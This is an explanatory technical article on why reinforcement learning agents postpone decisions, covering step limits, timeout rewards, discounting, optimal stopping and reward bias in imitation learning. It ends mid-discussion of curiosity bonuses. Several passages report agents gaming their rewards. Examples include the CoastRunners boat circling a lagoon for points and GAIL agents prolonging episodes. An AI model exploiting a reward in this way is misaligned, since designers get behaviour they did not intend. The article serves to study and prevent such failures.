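# Why reinforcement learning agents postpone decisions: step limits, rewards for timed-out episodes and discounting

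## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot's surroundings, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer chooses the rewards, and the agent learns whatever behaviour they favour, even if the designer intended something else.

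Suppose an agent must choose between two options, A and B. It holds one at a time, and at each step it can either commit to that option or switch to the other. The designer expects it to commit after a switch or two, but some agents learn to keep switching until a step limit ends the run without a decision. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until it ends for any reason. A delay loop is a repeated cycle of actions that keeps an episode going without settling the decision. Anyone who sets up such a task or judges its results needs to know when a delay loop earns the agent more reward than a decision would.

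The behaviour has no settled name, and no study seems to take it as its main subject. Murphy (2025) mentions it in passing in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, using the hypothetical example of a soccer-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. Such an agent might learn to keep switching between two states, touching the ball and letting go of it, and never try to win the game.

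Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, a suite of small diagnostic tasks, turned a similar pattern into a test. Their EarlyTerm task has three states. From state 0 every action leads to state 1. From state 1 one action leads back to state 0 and the other leads to state 2, which ends the episode. An agent that never takes the exit alternates between states 0 and 1 until the task stops after 10 steps. In one version every state carries a reward of −1, so the best course is to leave at the first chance. Two implementations of an algorithm named GAIL nevertheless did worse on this version, averaged over 15 training runs, than a policy that picks actions at random, because their agents had learned to prolong the episode. (GAIL infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and trains the agent on that inferred reward, so these agents were not maximising the −1s themselves.)

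### States, returns and values

A state describes the agent's situation. Until it ends, the A-or-B task has two states, holding A and holding B. In each state, the agent has two actions, switch and commit. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, and it can involve chance. For example, one policy for this task switches with probability 0.9 and commits with probability 0.1, whichever option the agent holds.

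Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1. The first reward counts in full, the next counts γ times its size, the one after that γ² times, and so on:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, where γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Setting γ = 1 is safe only if the episode is sure to end, because an endless run of undiscounted rewards can add up to an infinite sum. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a fixed maximum episode length keeps the return finite and so permits γ = 1, but that practitioners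 commonly keep γ below 1 even then.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Murphy illustrates state values with a corridor of three cells and a goal at one end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Under the best policy, which is always to move toward the goal, the cell beside the goal has value 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the far cell 0.81.

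An agent does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. It could wait until each episode ends and use the return it received. Many algorithms instead use bootstrapping, which means they take the reward just received and add γ times the current *estimate* of the next state's value, in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet. In the corridor, an agent that has already reached the goal once has an estimate of 1 for the cell beside the goal. When it next steps from the middle cell into that cell, it receives 0 and computes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 as its target for the middle cell. In the training run that Murphy traces, the estimates spread back from the goal one cell per episode, with the 1 appearing in the first episode, the 0.9 in the second and the 0.81 in the third.

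Bootstrapping requires the agent to estimate the value of the next state. When an episode ends, the value the agent should use depends on the reason it ended.

### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium is an open-source library that gives environments and learning algorithms a standard way to communicate. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Gymnasium* as the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which was the field's usual interface for years. The learning program calls a function named `step` with an action, and the function returns an observation, a reward and two yes-or-no signals, `terminated` and `truncated`.

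The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, defines both signals in *Env*, its reference page for this function. `terminated` is true when the agent has reached an end state that is part of the task, whether good, such as reaching a goal, or bad, such as moving into lava. `truncated` is true when a condition outside the task has ended the episode. This is usually a time limit, but it can also be something like a robot straying out of bounds.

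Episodes can end in both ways in CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. If the pole falls, the episode terminates. If the pole is still up at the time limit, the episode stops even though the task could continue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this example and ranks the distinction as the most consequential detail in implementing these algorithms.

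The current version of CartPole limits each episode to 500 steps, and a layer of code around the environment enforces this limit. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common* shows that this layer counts the steps and sets `truncated` to true once the count reaches the limit. It returns the environment's reward for that last step unchanged.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race in which an agent has to drive a certain number of laps as fast as possible. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly that many laps. It can cross the line at a speed that would put it into the wall a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its total reward. If the end is a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race went on, so it gives up some reward within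 the laps that count to drive more safely towards the end.

The two signals are fairly recent. Before version 0.26, `step` returned a single signal, `done`, for every kind of ending, and the cause was in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the change was made because most users had treated the two endings as identical, although a terminal state has a value of 0 and a truncated episode may still have value beyond the cut-off.

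Some tasks have a time limit as one of their own rules, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts the end of such a task as a termination, not a truncation. Pardo and colleagues make the same distinction. In a time-limited task, the agent has to do as well as it can within a fixed period. In a time-unlimited task, the period is indefinite, and the limit exists only during training, where frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. The designer has to decide which kind of limit applies, because an observer can't tell from watching a CartPole episode stop at step 500.

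Time limits also prevent an agent from "wandering in circles forever", as the Farama Foundation puts it, which is close to a description of a delay loop. A limit ends the loop, but whether it gives the agent any reason not to enter one depends on the rewards. This is easier to examine in a smaller problem than CartPole.

### The switch-or-commit example

The A-or-B task can be reduced to a few exact rules. At each step the agent does one of two things:

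- It switches to the other option. It receives the per-step reward c, and the episode continues.
- It commits to the option that it holds. It receives the reward R, and the episode terminates.

If the agent has switched T times without committing, the step limit truncates the episode, and the environment adds a timeout reward K to the reward for the last switch. Any of these rewards may be positive, negative or zero. Both options give the same reward R, and the agent learns nothing about either by switching. This is a strong simplification, because in many real tasks a second look at an option gives the agent information, which makes some delay worthwhile.

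EarlyTerm is similar to this example. It has a step limit of 10 and gives the same reward in every state, but the agent can leave from only one of the two states it alternates between.

Suppose that the agent switches t times and then commits, where t is any whole number from 0 to T − 1. It receives c on each of the first t steps, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on up to γ^(t−1). These weights form a geometric series, which sums to (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ). The reward R arrives one step later, with weight γ^t. The return is therefore

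**c(1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ) + γ^t·R**

An agent that never commits receives c on all T steps. The timeout reward comes together with the last c, on a step whose weight is γ^(T−1), so the exponent is T − 1 and not T:

**c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^(T−1)·K**

When γ = 1, the fractions become 0/0. Every weight is then 1, so the step counts t and T replace the fractions. Committing after t switches earns c·t + R, and never committing earns c·T + K. These four expressions follow from the rules by arithmetic alone. They hold whether or not the agent can see how many steps remain, because they describe what a course of action earns, not how an agent learns it.

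In this example, each switch gives a reward of c = −0.1, committing gives R = 1, the step limit is T = 5, the timeout reward is K = −0.5, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The table shows an episode for each of two agents, one that commits after two switches and one that never commits.

| Step | Weight | Reward, commits after 2 switches | Discounted | Reward, never commits | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
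| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.100 | −0.1 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.090 | −0.1 | −0.090 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.810 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| 4 | 0.729 | – | – | −0.1 | −0.073 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | – | – | −0.6 | −0.394 |
| Return | | | 0.620 | | −0.738 |

The formulas give the same totals. For the agent that commits, the return is −0.1 × (1 − 0.81)/0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = −0.19 + 0.81 = 0.62. For the agent that never does, it is −0.1 × (1 − 0.59049)/0.1 + 0.6561 × (−0.5) = −0.410 − 0.328 = −0.738. Without discounting, the returns would be 2 × (−0.1) + 1 = 0.8 and 5 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −1. These numbers only illustrate how the returns are calculated.

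An agent that switches T − 1 times and commits on the last step has made its decision, so under the rules it earns R and no K. But Gymnasium's time-limit layer sets `truncated` to true on that step regardless, so `terminated` and `truncated` are both true. Code that adds K whenever `truncated` is true will therefore add it to some episodes in which the agent decided. The safe condition for adding K is that `truncated` is true and `terminated` is false.

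That leaves the designer four settings to control: the per-step reward c, the step limit T, the timeout reward K and the discount factor γ. The designer also chooses R, but it can serve as the unit for the other rewards. Multiplying c, R and K by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number without changing their order, so only the sizes of c and K relative to R matter.

The four settings are controlled in different parts of the program. The environment defines the reward c. T is an argument to the time-limit layer, and anyone can override it when creating the environment. Gymnasium has no separate setting for K, and the time-limit layer leaves the last reward unchanged, so K is 0 unless someone adds it. The discount factor γ is usually set in the learning algorithm. The Farama Foundation considered having `step` return a discount factor in place of `done`, as Google's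 TensorFlow Agents library does, but decided against it, partly because the interface is meant to describe environments without favoring any way of solving them. An experimenter who takes an environment from one source and an algorithm from another may therefore be using a combination of c, T, K and γ that nobody chose together.

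## Working out whether postponing pays

Before training an agent, a designer can work out on paper which behaviour a given combination of step limit, timeout reward and discount factor favours. This calculation does not predict what a particular algorithm will learn.

### The one-step test

Leave the step limit aside for the moment. If the agent commits now, it receives R. If it switches once and then commits, it receives c now and R one step later, for a return of c + γR. Delaying by one step therefore pays when

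**c + γR > R, or equivalently c > (1 − γ)R**

The quantity (1 − γ)R is what the agent loses by receiving R one step late, and c is what it earns for waiting.

The same inequality determines whether the agent should ever commit. An agent that switches forever receives c, γc, γ²c and so on, which add up to c/(1 − γ). This exceeds R exactly when c exceeds (1 − γ)R. The two conditions coincide because the return from committing after t switches can also take this form:

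R + (1 − γ^t) × (c/(1 − γ) − R)

As t grows, 1 − γ^t rises from 0 towards 1, so each extra switch moves the return away from R towards c/(1 − γ). Switching a few times and then committing is therefore never the single best plan. The agent does best never to commit if c/(1 − γ) is larger than R, and to commit at once if R is larger.

With R = 1 and c = 0.02, the threshold is 1 − γ = 0.02, or γ = 0.98. The table gives the returns at, below and above that value.

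| Course of action | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit after 1 switch | 0.97 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Commit after 10 switches | 0.76 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Commit after 100 switches | 0.40 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Never commit | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |

The rewards are the same in all three columns. At γ = 0.95, an agent does better by deciding immediately, but at γ = 0.99, an agent that never decides earns twice as much as one that decides immediately.

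*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes a standard result that discounting by γ gives the same expected return as not discounting but letting the episode end at random, with probability 1 − γ, at every step. At the threshold of γ = 0.98, each switch therefore carries a 2% chance that the episode ends before the agent can collect its reward of 1 for committing. The expected loss is 0.02, equal to the reward for switching. An agent that never commits lasts 50 steps on average, so its expected return is 50 × 0.02 = 1, the same as if it had committed immediately.

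This kind of comparison belongs to optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to take an action whose payoff depends on its timing. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a text on the subject, defines the one-stage look-ahead rule, which is to stop as soon as the payoff for stopping is at least the expected payoff for continuing one stage and then stopping. *Optimality of the one step look-ahead stopping times* (2016) uses a discounted version, which multiplies the later payoff by a factor of at most 1 before subtracting the present one. Adding the per-step reward, as the lecture notes *Optimal stopping* do, gives the benefit of delaying by one step, which here is c + γR − R.

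If a best stopping rule exists and the one-step comparison favours continuing, then continuing is right, but the comparison can be wrong when it favours stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of a payoff that is 1 now, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and 0 from then on. An agent that looks one step ahead would take the 1, but the best plan is to wait for the 2. This can't happen in a finite problem that is monotone, meaning that once the comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage whatever happens. In the switch-or-commit example, c and R never change, so the comparison gives the same result at every step.

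Delaying a decision can match or beat deciding immediately for any of four reasons: the agent receives rewards for continuing, deciding leads to a loss, switching and committing earn the same return, or the reward grows while the agent waits.

### When continuing is paid

A delay loop earns more than deciding only if c exceeds (1 − γ)R. This threshold is 1% of R at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999, and at γ = 1 any positive c is enough. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted therefore also lowers the value of c above which the agent does best by never deciding. Raising R raises the threshold. At γ = 0.99, c = 0.02 exceeds it when R = 1 but not when R = 3.

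With γ = 1 and no step limit, an agent that switches forever collects infinite total reward, more than it could get by deciding. With a step limit, the threshold also depends on T and K.

Many loops give a reward on only some of their steps. Murphy's soccer agent, for example, gets its bonus when it touches the ball but not when it lets go. Suppose a loop gives a reward of 0.05 on every second switch and nothing on the others, with R = 1 and γ = 0.99. Just before an unrewarded switch, the one-step test compares 0.99 with 1 and favours committing. But two switches followed by a commitment return 0 + 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.9801 × 1 = 1.03, which is more than committing immediately. The designer should therefore apply the test to one whole cycle of the loop rather than a single action.

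### When deciding brings a loss

A delay loop can also give a higher return than committing when each switch earns nothing. Suppose that c = 0 and committing gives a reward of R = −1. With γ = 0.98, committing at once returns −1, committing after 50 switches returns −0.36, and never committing returns 0. Discounting shrinks future losses as well as future gains, so the agent always does better by putting the loss off for one more step. Postponing passes the test for every γ below 1, because (1 − γ)R is negative and c = 0 exceeds it.

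Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) analysed episodes whose only reward is a positive one on the last step, as part of a method for planning a space shuttle's re-entry (*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*). If an episode has H steps, its return is γ^(H−1) times the final reward, so an agent choosing between two episodes with the same final reward prefers the shorter one. If the final reward is negative, the agent prefers the longer one.

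R is the expected reward for committing, which depends on how often the agent is right, so it can be negative without the designer noticing. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −3. The agent breaks even at 75% accuracy. If it is right 60% of the time, then R = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, and it does better not to decide. At γ = 0.98, the penalty for each switch would have to exceed 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 to make committing the better choice.

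With γ = 1, the one-step test doesn't show that never committing is best. Committing now and committing after one switch both return −1, but never committing returns 0. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has a similar counterexample, in which stopping at stage n returns 1/(n + 1) and never stopping returns 2. The reward for stopping falls at each stage, so every one-step comparison favours stopping, but the only best plan is never to stop.

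The remedy is to also compare the payoff for stopping now with the expected payoff for never stopping. In the switch-or-commit example with γ = 1 and no step limit, the total reward for never committing is infinite if c is positive, minus infinity if c is negative and 0 if c = 0. When c = 0, committing is therefore better than never committing if R is positive, and worse if R is negative.

*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) gives an undiscounted example with a single state. At each step the agent chooses a penalty from 0 to 1. Any positive penalty ends the task, and a penalty of 0 leaves the agent where it is. The penalty for leaving can be arbitrarily small but never 0, so the only optimal policy is to stay forever.

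Some planning methods don't find that policy. Policy iteration calculates the value of each action under a starting policy, replaces any choice that has a lower value than an alternative, and repeats until nothing changes. If R = −1, c = 0 and γ = 1, and the starting policy is to commit at once, then committing has value −1, and so does switching once before committing. The method finds no improvement and stops, although never committing would return 0. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) notes that policy iteration can stop at a suboptimal policy in undiscounted problems where costs are never negative. The designer in this example would get the decision they wanted, but only because the calculation started from the policy of committing at once.

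### When switching and committing tie

Now let R = 1, c = 0 and γ = 1, again with no step limit. An agent that commits to either option earns 1, however many times it switches first. Switching earns 0 and leaves the agent able to earn 1 later, so its optimal value is also 0 + 1 = 1. The two actions tie at every step, but an agent that always switches earns 0.

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value in each state. In an ordinary discounted task, this is optimal if the agent has the correct optimal values, but here it may not be, because switching and committing are tied. No single switch is a mistake, since the agent can still earn 1 afterwards. But the agent must commit at some point to earn anything, and the two actions have equal value at every step. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and that action is to switch, the agent will loop forever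 even though its values are accurate.

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) gives the missing condition. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing. A thrifty policy takes only actions that preserve the best attainable value. An equalizing policy, roughly speaking, leaves no value uncollected in the long run. Always switching is thrifty because the agent could still earn 1 even after a million switches, but it is not equalizing because the agent never collects that reward.

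A loop with more than two states can produce the same tie. An end component is a set of states that an agent can move among forever, reaching any of them from any other. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that every state in an end component has the same maximal probability of reaching a given target. Options A and B form an end component, and if the target is a commitment, that probability is 1 in both. In a larger loop with a free exit, it would also be 1 in every state, so the state values would not show the agent which way to go.

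Correct values are also harder to find without discounting. Let V be the optimal value of holding either option. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, sets V equal to the better of committing and switching:

V = max(1, V)

V = 1 solves this equation, but so does any larger number, such as V = 5. An agent that estimates V = 5 would value switching at 5 and committing at 1, so it would keep switching in pursuit of a reward that does not exist. With discounting, the equation becomes V = max(1, γV), and V = 1 is the only solution.

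*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves a related result for tasks whose goals are written in temporal logic. A discount factor below 1 guarantees that the Bellman equation has a unique solution. With a factor of 1, the solution is unique only if the value is set to zero in every closed group of states where the agent can never earn a reward.

Discounting also corrects bad estimates. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each round of updates shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its former size. Suppose the estimate of V starts at 5. With γ = 0.9, it falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 1 at the sixteenth update. With γ = 0.99, it reaches 1 after 161 updates, and with γ = 1 it stays at 5.

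*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) shows this kind of failure in an algorithm that approaches the true value from above and below. In a small example with a loop, the true value is 1/2, but the upper estimate starts at 1 and never falls, because staying in the loop always appears to be worth 1. Finding the best exit from the loop fixes this, because that exit gives realistic information about the loop's value.

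Mathematicians have known for decades that undiscounted problems behave differently from discounted ones. David Blackwell studied undiscounted problems in which rewards are never negative, a class that includes this tie. Peerzada (2024) explains in *Positive Dynamic Programming* that not all of Blackwell's earlier results on discounted problems extend to this class.

Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, considers shortest-path problems, where an agent tries to reach an end state at the lowest total cost. He calls a policy proper if it is certain to terminate from every starting state, and improper otherwise. In some problems with zero-length cycles, which are loops that cost nothing to go round, the lowest cost over *all* policies doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation. A delay loop with c = 0 and γ = 1 is such a cycle. Bertsekas instead optimises over a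 restricted set of well-behaved policies, modelled on the proper ones.

All of these results are for exactly calculated values. When two actions are equally good, an agent that learns by trial and error will rarely estimate their values as exactly equal, so small errors will decide which one it takes.

A small penalty per step removes the tie. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) uses this method. When every step has a positive penalty, any policy that may fail to terminate has an infinite expected total penalty from at least one state, and the best policy is proper. In the switch-or-commit example with c = −0.001, committing immediately returns 1, switching once and then committing returns 0.999, and the return from switching forever falls without limit.

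Discounting also penalizes postponing. With γ = 0.999 and c = 0, one switch lowers the return to 0.999, and never committing returns 0. Dewanto and Gallagher call the undiscounted total "underselective" because it can rank policies as equal when discounting would separate them. Here, that total is the same whether the agent commits now or after 1,000 switches. With either fix, the two actions' returns differ by only 0.001, so the agent needs accurate estimates to benefit.

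The designer can also leave the rewards alone and have the agent commit whenever the two actions tie. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, adopt this convention for undiscounted problems in which the costs of stopping and continuing are never negative. They prove that acting greedily on the correct values is then optimal, given one main assumption. The assumption concerns a very patient agent, which stops only when stopping costs no more than one further step of waiting. This agent must be certain to stop eventually, and its expected waiting costs must stay within a fixed bound.

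The theorem's assumption suits tasks in which circumstances gradually lead to a decision. It fails for a loop in which nothing changes and stopping carries a larger penalty than one step of waiting, because the patient agent then never stops. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a loop, even if the best choice is obvious.

### When the payoff grows with waiting

So far R has stayed the same however long the agent waits. Suppose instead that the payoff for committing rises by a fraction g at each step, as it might for an agent deciding when to sell an asset that keeps gaining value. Let c = 0. Committing after t switches pays R(1 + g)^t, and with discounting its return is R × (γ(1 + g))^t. Delay pays whenever

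**γ(1 + g) > 1**

At γ = 0.98, postponing pays only if the reward grows by more than about 2.04% per step. With R = 1 and g = 0.03, the discounted return is 1 if the agent commits immediately, about 2.5 if it commits after 100 switches and about 108 if it commits after 500.

No best stopping time exists in this case, because committing one step later is always better, but an agent that never commits receives nothing. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* discusses problems of this type, in which an agent following the one-stage look-ahead rule continues at every stage. The chapter calls the rule "the worst of all stopping rules" for these problems, because the agent waits forever and earns nothing. The guarantee about continuing therefore applies only if a best rule exists.

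When the reward for deciding grows over time, each postponement helps only if the agent eventually decides. An agent in a loop that gives it a reward c at every step, however, does well even if it never decides.

There can be no best time to commit even when the reward is bounded. Suppose γ = 1 and committing after t switches gives a reward of t/(t + 1), so that the possible rewards are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. One more switch always increases the reward, but the agent gives up much less by committing than it would if the reward grew without limit. An agent that commits after 99 switches receives 0.99 and could have gained less than 0.01 more by waiting.

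If the payoff grows by a fixed *amount* per step and γ is below 1, there is a best time to commit. Suppose the payoff starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 per step, with γ = 0.98. The percentage gain from waiting shrinks as the payoff grows. After 39 switches the payoff is 4.9, and the next payoff, 5.0, is also worth 4.9 once discounted by a step. Committing then gives the highest possible return, 2.23. The one-step test finds this answer because the problem is monotone.

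A deadline also creates a best time to commit, even under percentage growth. An agent that must commit by a given step should wait until that step.

### Waiting for information

Some waiting is sensible because the agent learns from it. Peng and colleagues apply their theorem to a classic problem from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which a decision-maker has to decide which of two probability distributions some data come from. Each further sample carries a fixed penalty, and a wrong decision brings a loss. Although the problem has no discounting, they prove that a best policy exists as long as the two distributions differ. The samples move the decision-maker's belief towards certainty. Once the expected loss from a mistake is no more than the penalty for one sample, another sample can't be worth taking, so the decision-maker stops waiting.

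The one-step test needs a small change to cover such cases. Delaying by one step increases the expected return when c + γR′ exceeds R, where R′ is the expected reward for committing after the next step. In the switch-or-commit example, R′ equals R because the agent learns nothing by switching.

Suppose one of two options is right and the agent has no idea which. It gets a reward of 1 for committing to the right option and 0 for committing to the wrong one. Each look reduces the reward by 0.05 and points to the right option 80% of the time, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). If the agent commits at once, it earns 0.5 on average. If it looks once and then commits to the option indicated, it earns 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 on average, so it is better to look first.

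The one-step test can undervalue information. After the first look, the agent is 80% sure. If it looks once more and then commits, it will still be right 80% of the time on average, so the second look seems to reduce the expected return by 0.05. But if the second look contradicts the first, the agent is back where it began and can look a third time. With that option included, the expected return from the second look is 0.83, compared with 0.8 from committing. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a statistical example in which planning one or two steps ahead favours taking no observations, but the first observation is worth taking when the plan allows for stopping after one or continuing to 41.

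How much information the agent should gather depends on the task, but the gain in R′ must come from something the agent can still learn. If it learns everything about an option the first time it holds it, one switch is enough to see both options. If it keeps switching after that, the cause is the rewards, the discounting or an error in what it has learned.

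## Checking the reward for each step

In the switch-or-commit example, the rules set the per-step reward c. In a real experiment, it often comes from a bonus meant to guide the agent or from a reward function that the program learns, and the designer may not know its size or even its sign. The EarlyTerm task of Freire and colleagues, the closest experimental match to a delay loop, shows how much the sign matters.

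In the version of EarlyTerm described earlier, every reward is −1 and the agent should leave at the first chance. In a second version, every reward is +1, so the agent should stay until the step limit. If each step brings one reward, an agent that leaves at the first chance receives 2 rewards, one that never leaves receives 10, and one that picks actions at random receives 3.875 on average. Freire and colleagues rescaled the returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

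| Behaviour | Return, all +1 | Score | Return, all −1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first chance | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1 |
| Acts at random | 3.875 | 0 | −3.875 | 0 |
| Never leaves | 10 | 1 | −10 | −3.27 |

The two implementations of GAIL that did worse than random in the −1 version, from the code libraries *imitation* and Stable Baselines, matched the expert in the +1 version. A third, written by Justin Fu, matched the expert in the −1 version and did worse than random in the +1 version. The expert stayed in the +1 version and left in the −1 version, but the first two implementations tended to stay in both, and Fu's tended to leave in both. An experimenter who had run only the +1 version would have concluded that the first two imitated the expert very well.

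A method that learns its reward by comparing short segments of behaviour to see which is better failed in a different way. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested used segments of equal length, which always have equal total reward in EarlyTerm. The comparisons therefore gave no information about whether to stay or leave, and the agent kept its initial random reward function. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

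### Why learned rewards favour staying or leaving

The cause of the GAIL results was already known. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced it to the value of a finished episode. GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward depends on D, and programmers use several formulas for it:

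- −log(1 − D) is never negative.
- log D is never positive.
- log D − log(1 − D) can have either sign.

None of these applies after the episode has ended, and most implementations count all later rewards as 0. With the first formula, each further step adds a reward of at least 0, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the expert did (survival bias). With the second, each further step is a loss, so the agent gains by ending the episode (termination bias).

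Kostrikov and colleagues worked through a three-state example that is almost the same as EarlyTerm. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator never sees the expert go back, so that move earns about 0. If r₁₂ is the reward for moving from 1 to 2, and r₂g is the reward for moving to the goal, the detour earns less than the expert's route only if

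r₁₂ < r₂g × (1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, r₁₂ must therefore be less than about 2% of r₂g. A fully trained discriminator gives a much higher ratio. Half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's moves go from 1 to 2, so D = 0.5 for that move. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are 0.30 and 0.48, and r₁₂ is 63% of r₂g. Putting this ratio into the inequality shows that the detour increases the agent's return at any γ above about 0.73.

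Their correction is to let the program learn what it is worth to have finished. When an episode reaches a terminal state, the program adds an artificial "absorbing" state in which the agent then stays forever, and it does the same to the expert's demonstrations. The discriminator then sees that the expert ends up there, and it can give that state a reward rₐ of its own. The last real step now returns

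r + γ·rₐ/(1 − γ)

where r is the ordinary reward for that step. At γ = 0.99 the second term is 99 times rₐ, so even a small learned reward for having finished can outweigh a long run of rewards in a loop. Kostrikov and colleagues found this closed formula much less stable in practice than letting the algorithm learn the value of the absorbing state step by step.

They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With the correction, it quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

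A test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose, shows that a biased reward can make an agent look skilled. The researchers fixed D at 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. Because the Hopper task is mostly a matter of staying in the episode, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

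### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, looked for a simpler fix. They imagined a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. On the last step of the task, the agent can finish and receive R, or it can take a wrong action, then a right one, and keep alternating. Alternating earns 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²). This exceeds R when the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and most experimenters use values far higher than that.

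If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the same loop returns −R/(1 + γ), which is negative at any discount factor. The formula log D − log(1 − D), which Jena and colleagues call neutral, can produce such rewards. In the three-state example above, it gives 0 for the move from state 1 to state 2, a positive reward for the move to the goal and a large negative reward for going back.

They compared the formulas on five small grid tasks, with three training runs per method and 20 test episodes per run. In the first two tasks, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by making a mistake, such as opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

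| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed positive, no learning from the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Fixed negative, no learning from the expert | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

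The agents with always-positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment, so the delay loop does occur in trained agents. The fixed-reward row shows that a constant positive reward is enough to cause it.

Kostrikov's correction did poorly on GoToDoor, which has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, although only the red one counts as success. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so the agent gets the same reward for having finished whichever door it opens. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, which may partly explain the low scores.

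The neutral formula did best, but all five tasks require the agent to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that this formula, which the earlier method AIRL uses, has a weakness in tasks where the agent has to survive. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from an expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes quickly. A formula that allows both positive and negative rewards may still produce mostly one sign at a given stage of training. An experimenter should therefore log the average reward per step throughout training and compare it with (1 − γ) times the reward for deciding.

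### Bonuses that rewarded delay

Designers have created the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players generally try to finish the race, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect this, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

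Curiosity bonuses created a less obvious loop. They are meant for tasks in which the real reward is so rare that an agent acting at random may never find it. In one common design, the program predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's bonus is the prediction error. Places the agent has visited often become predictable and stop earning a bonus, so it moves on to new ones.

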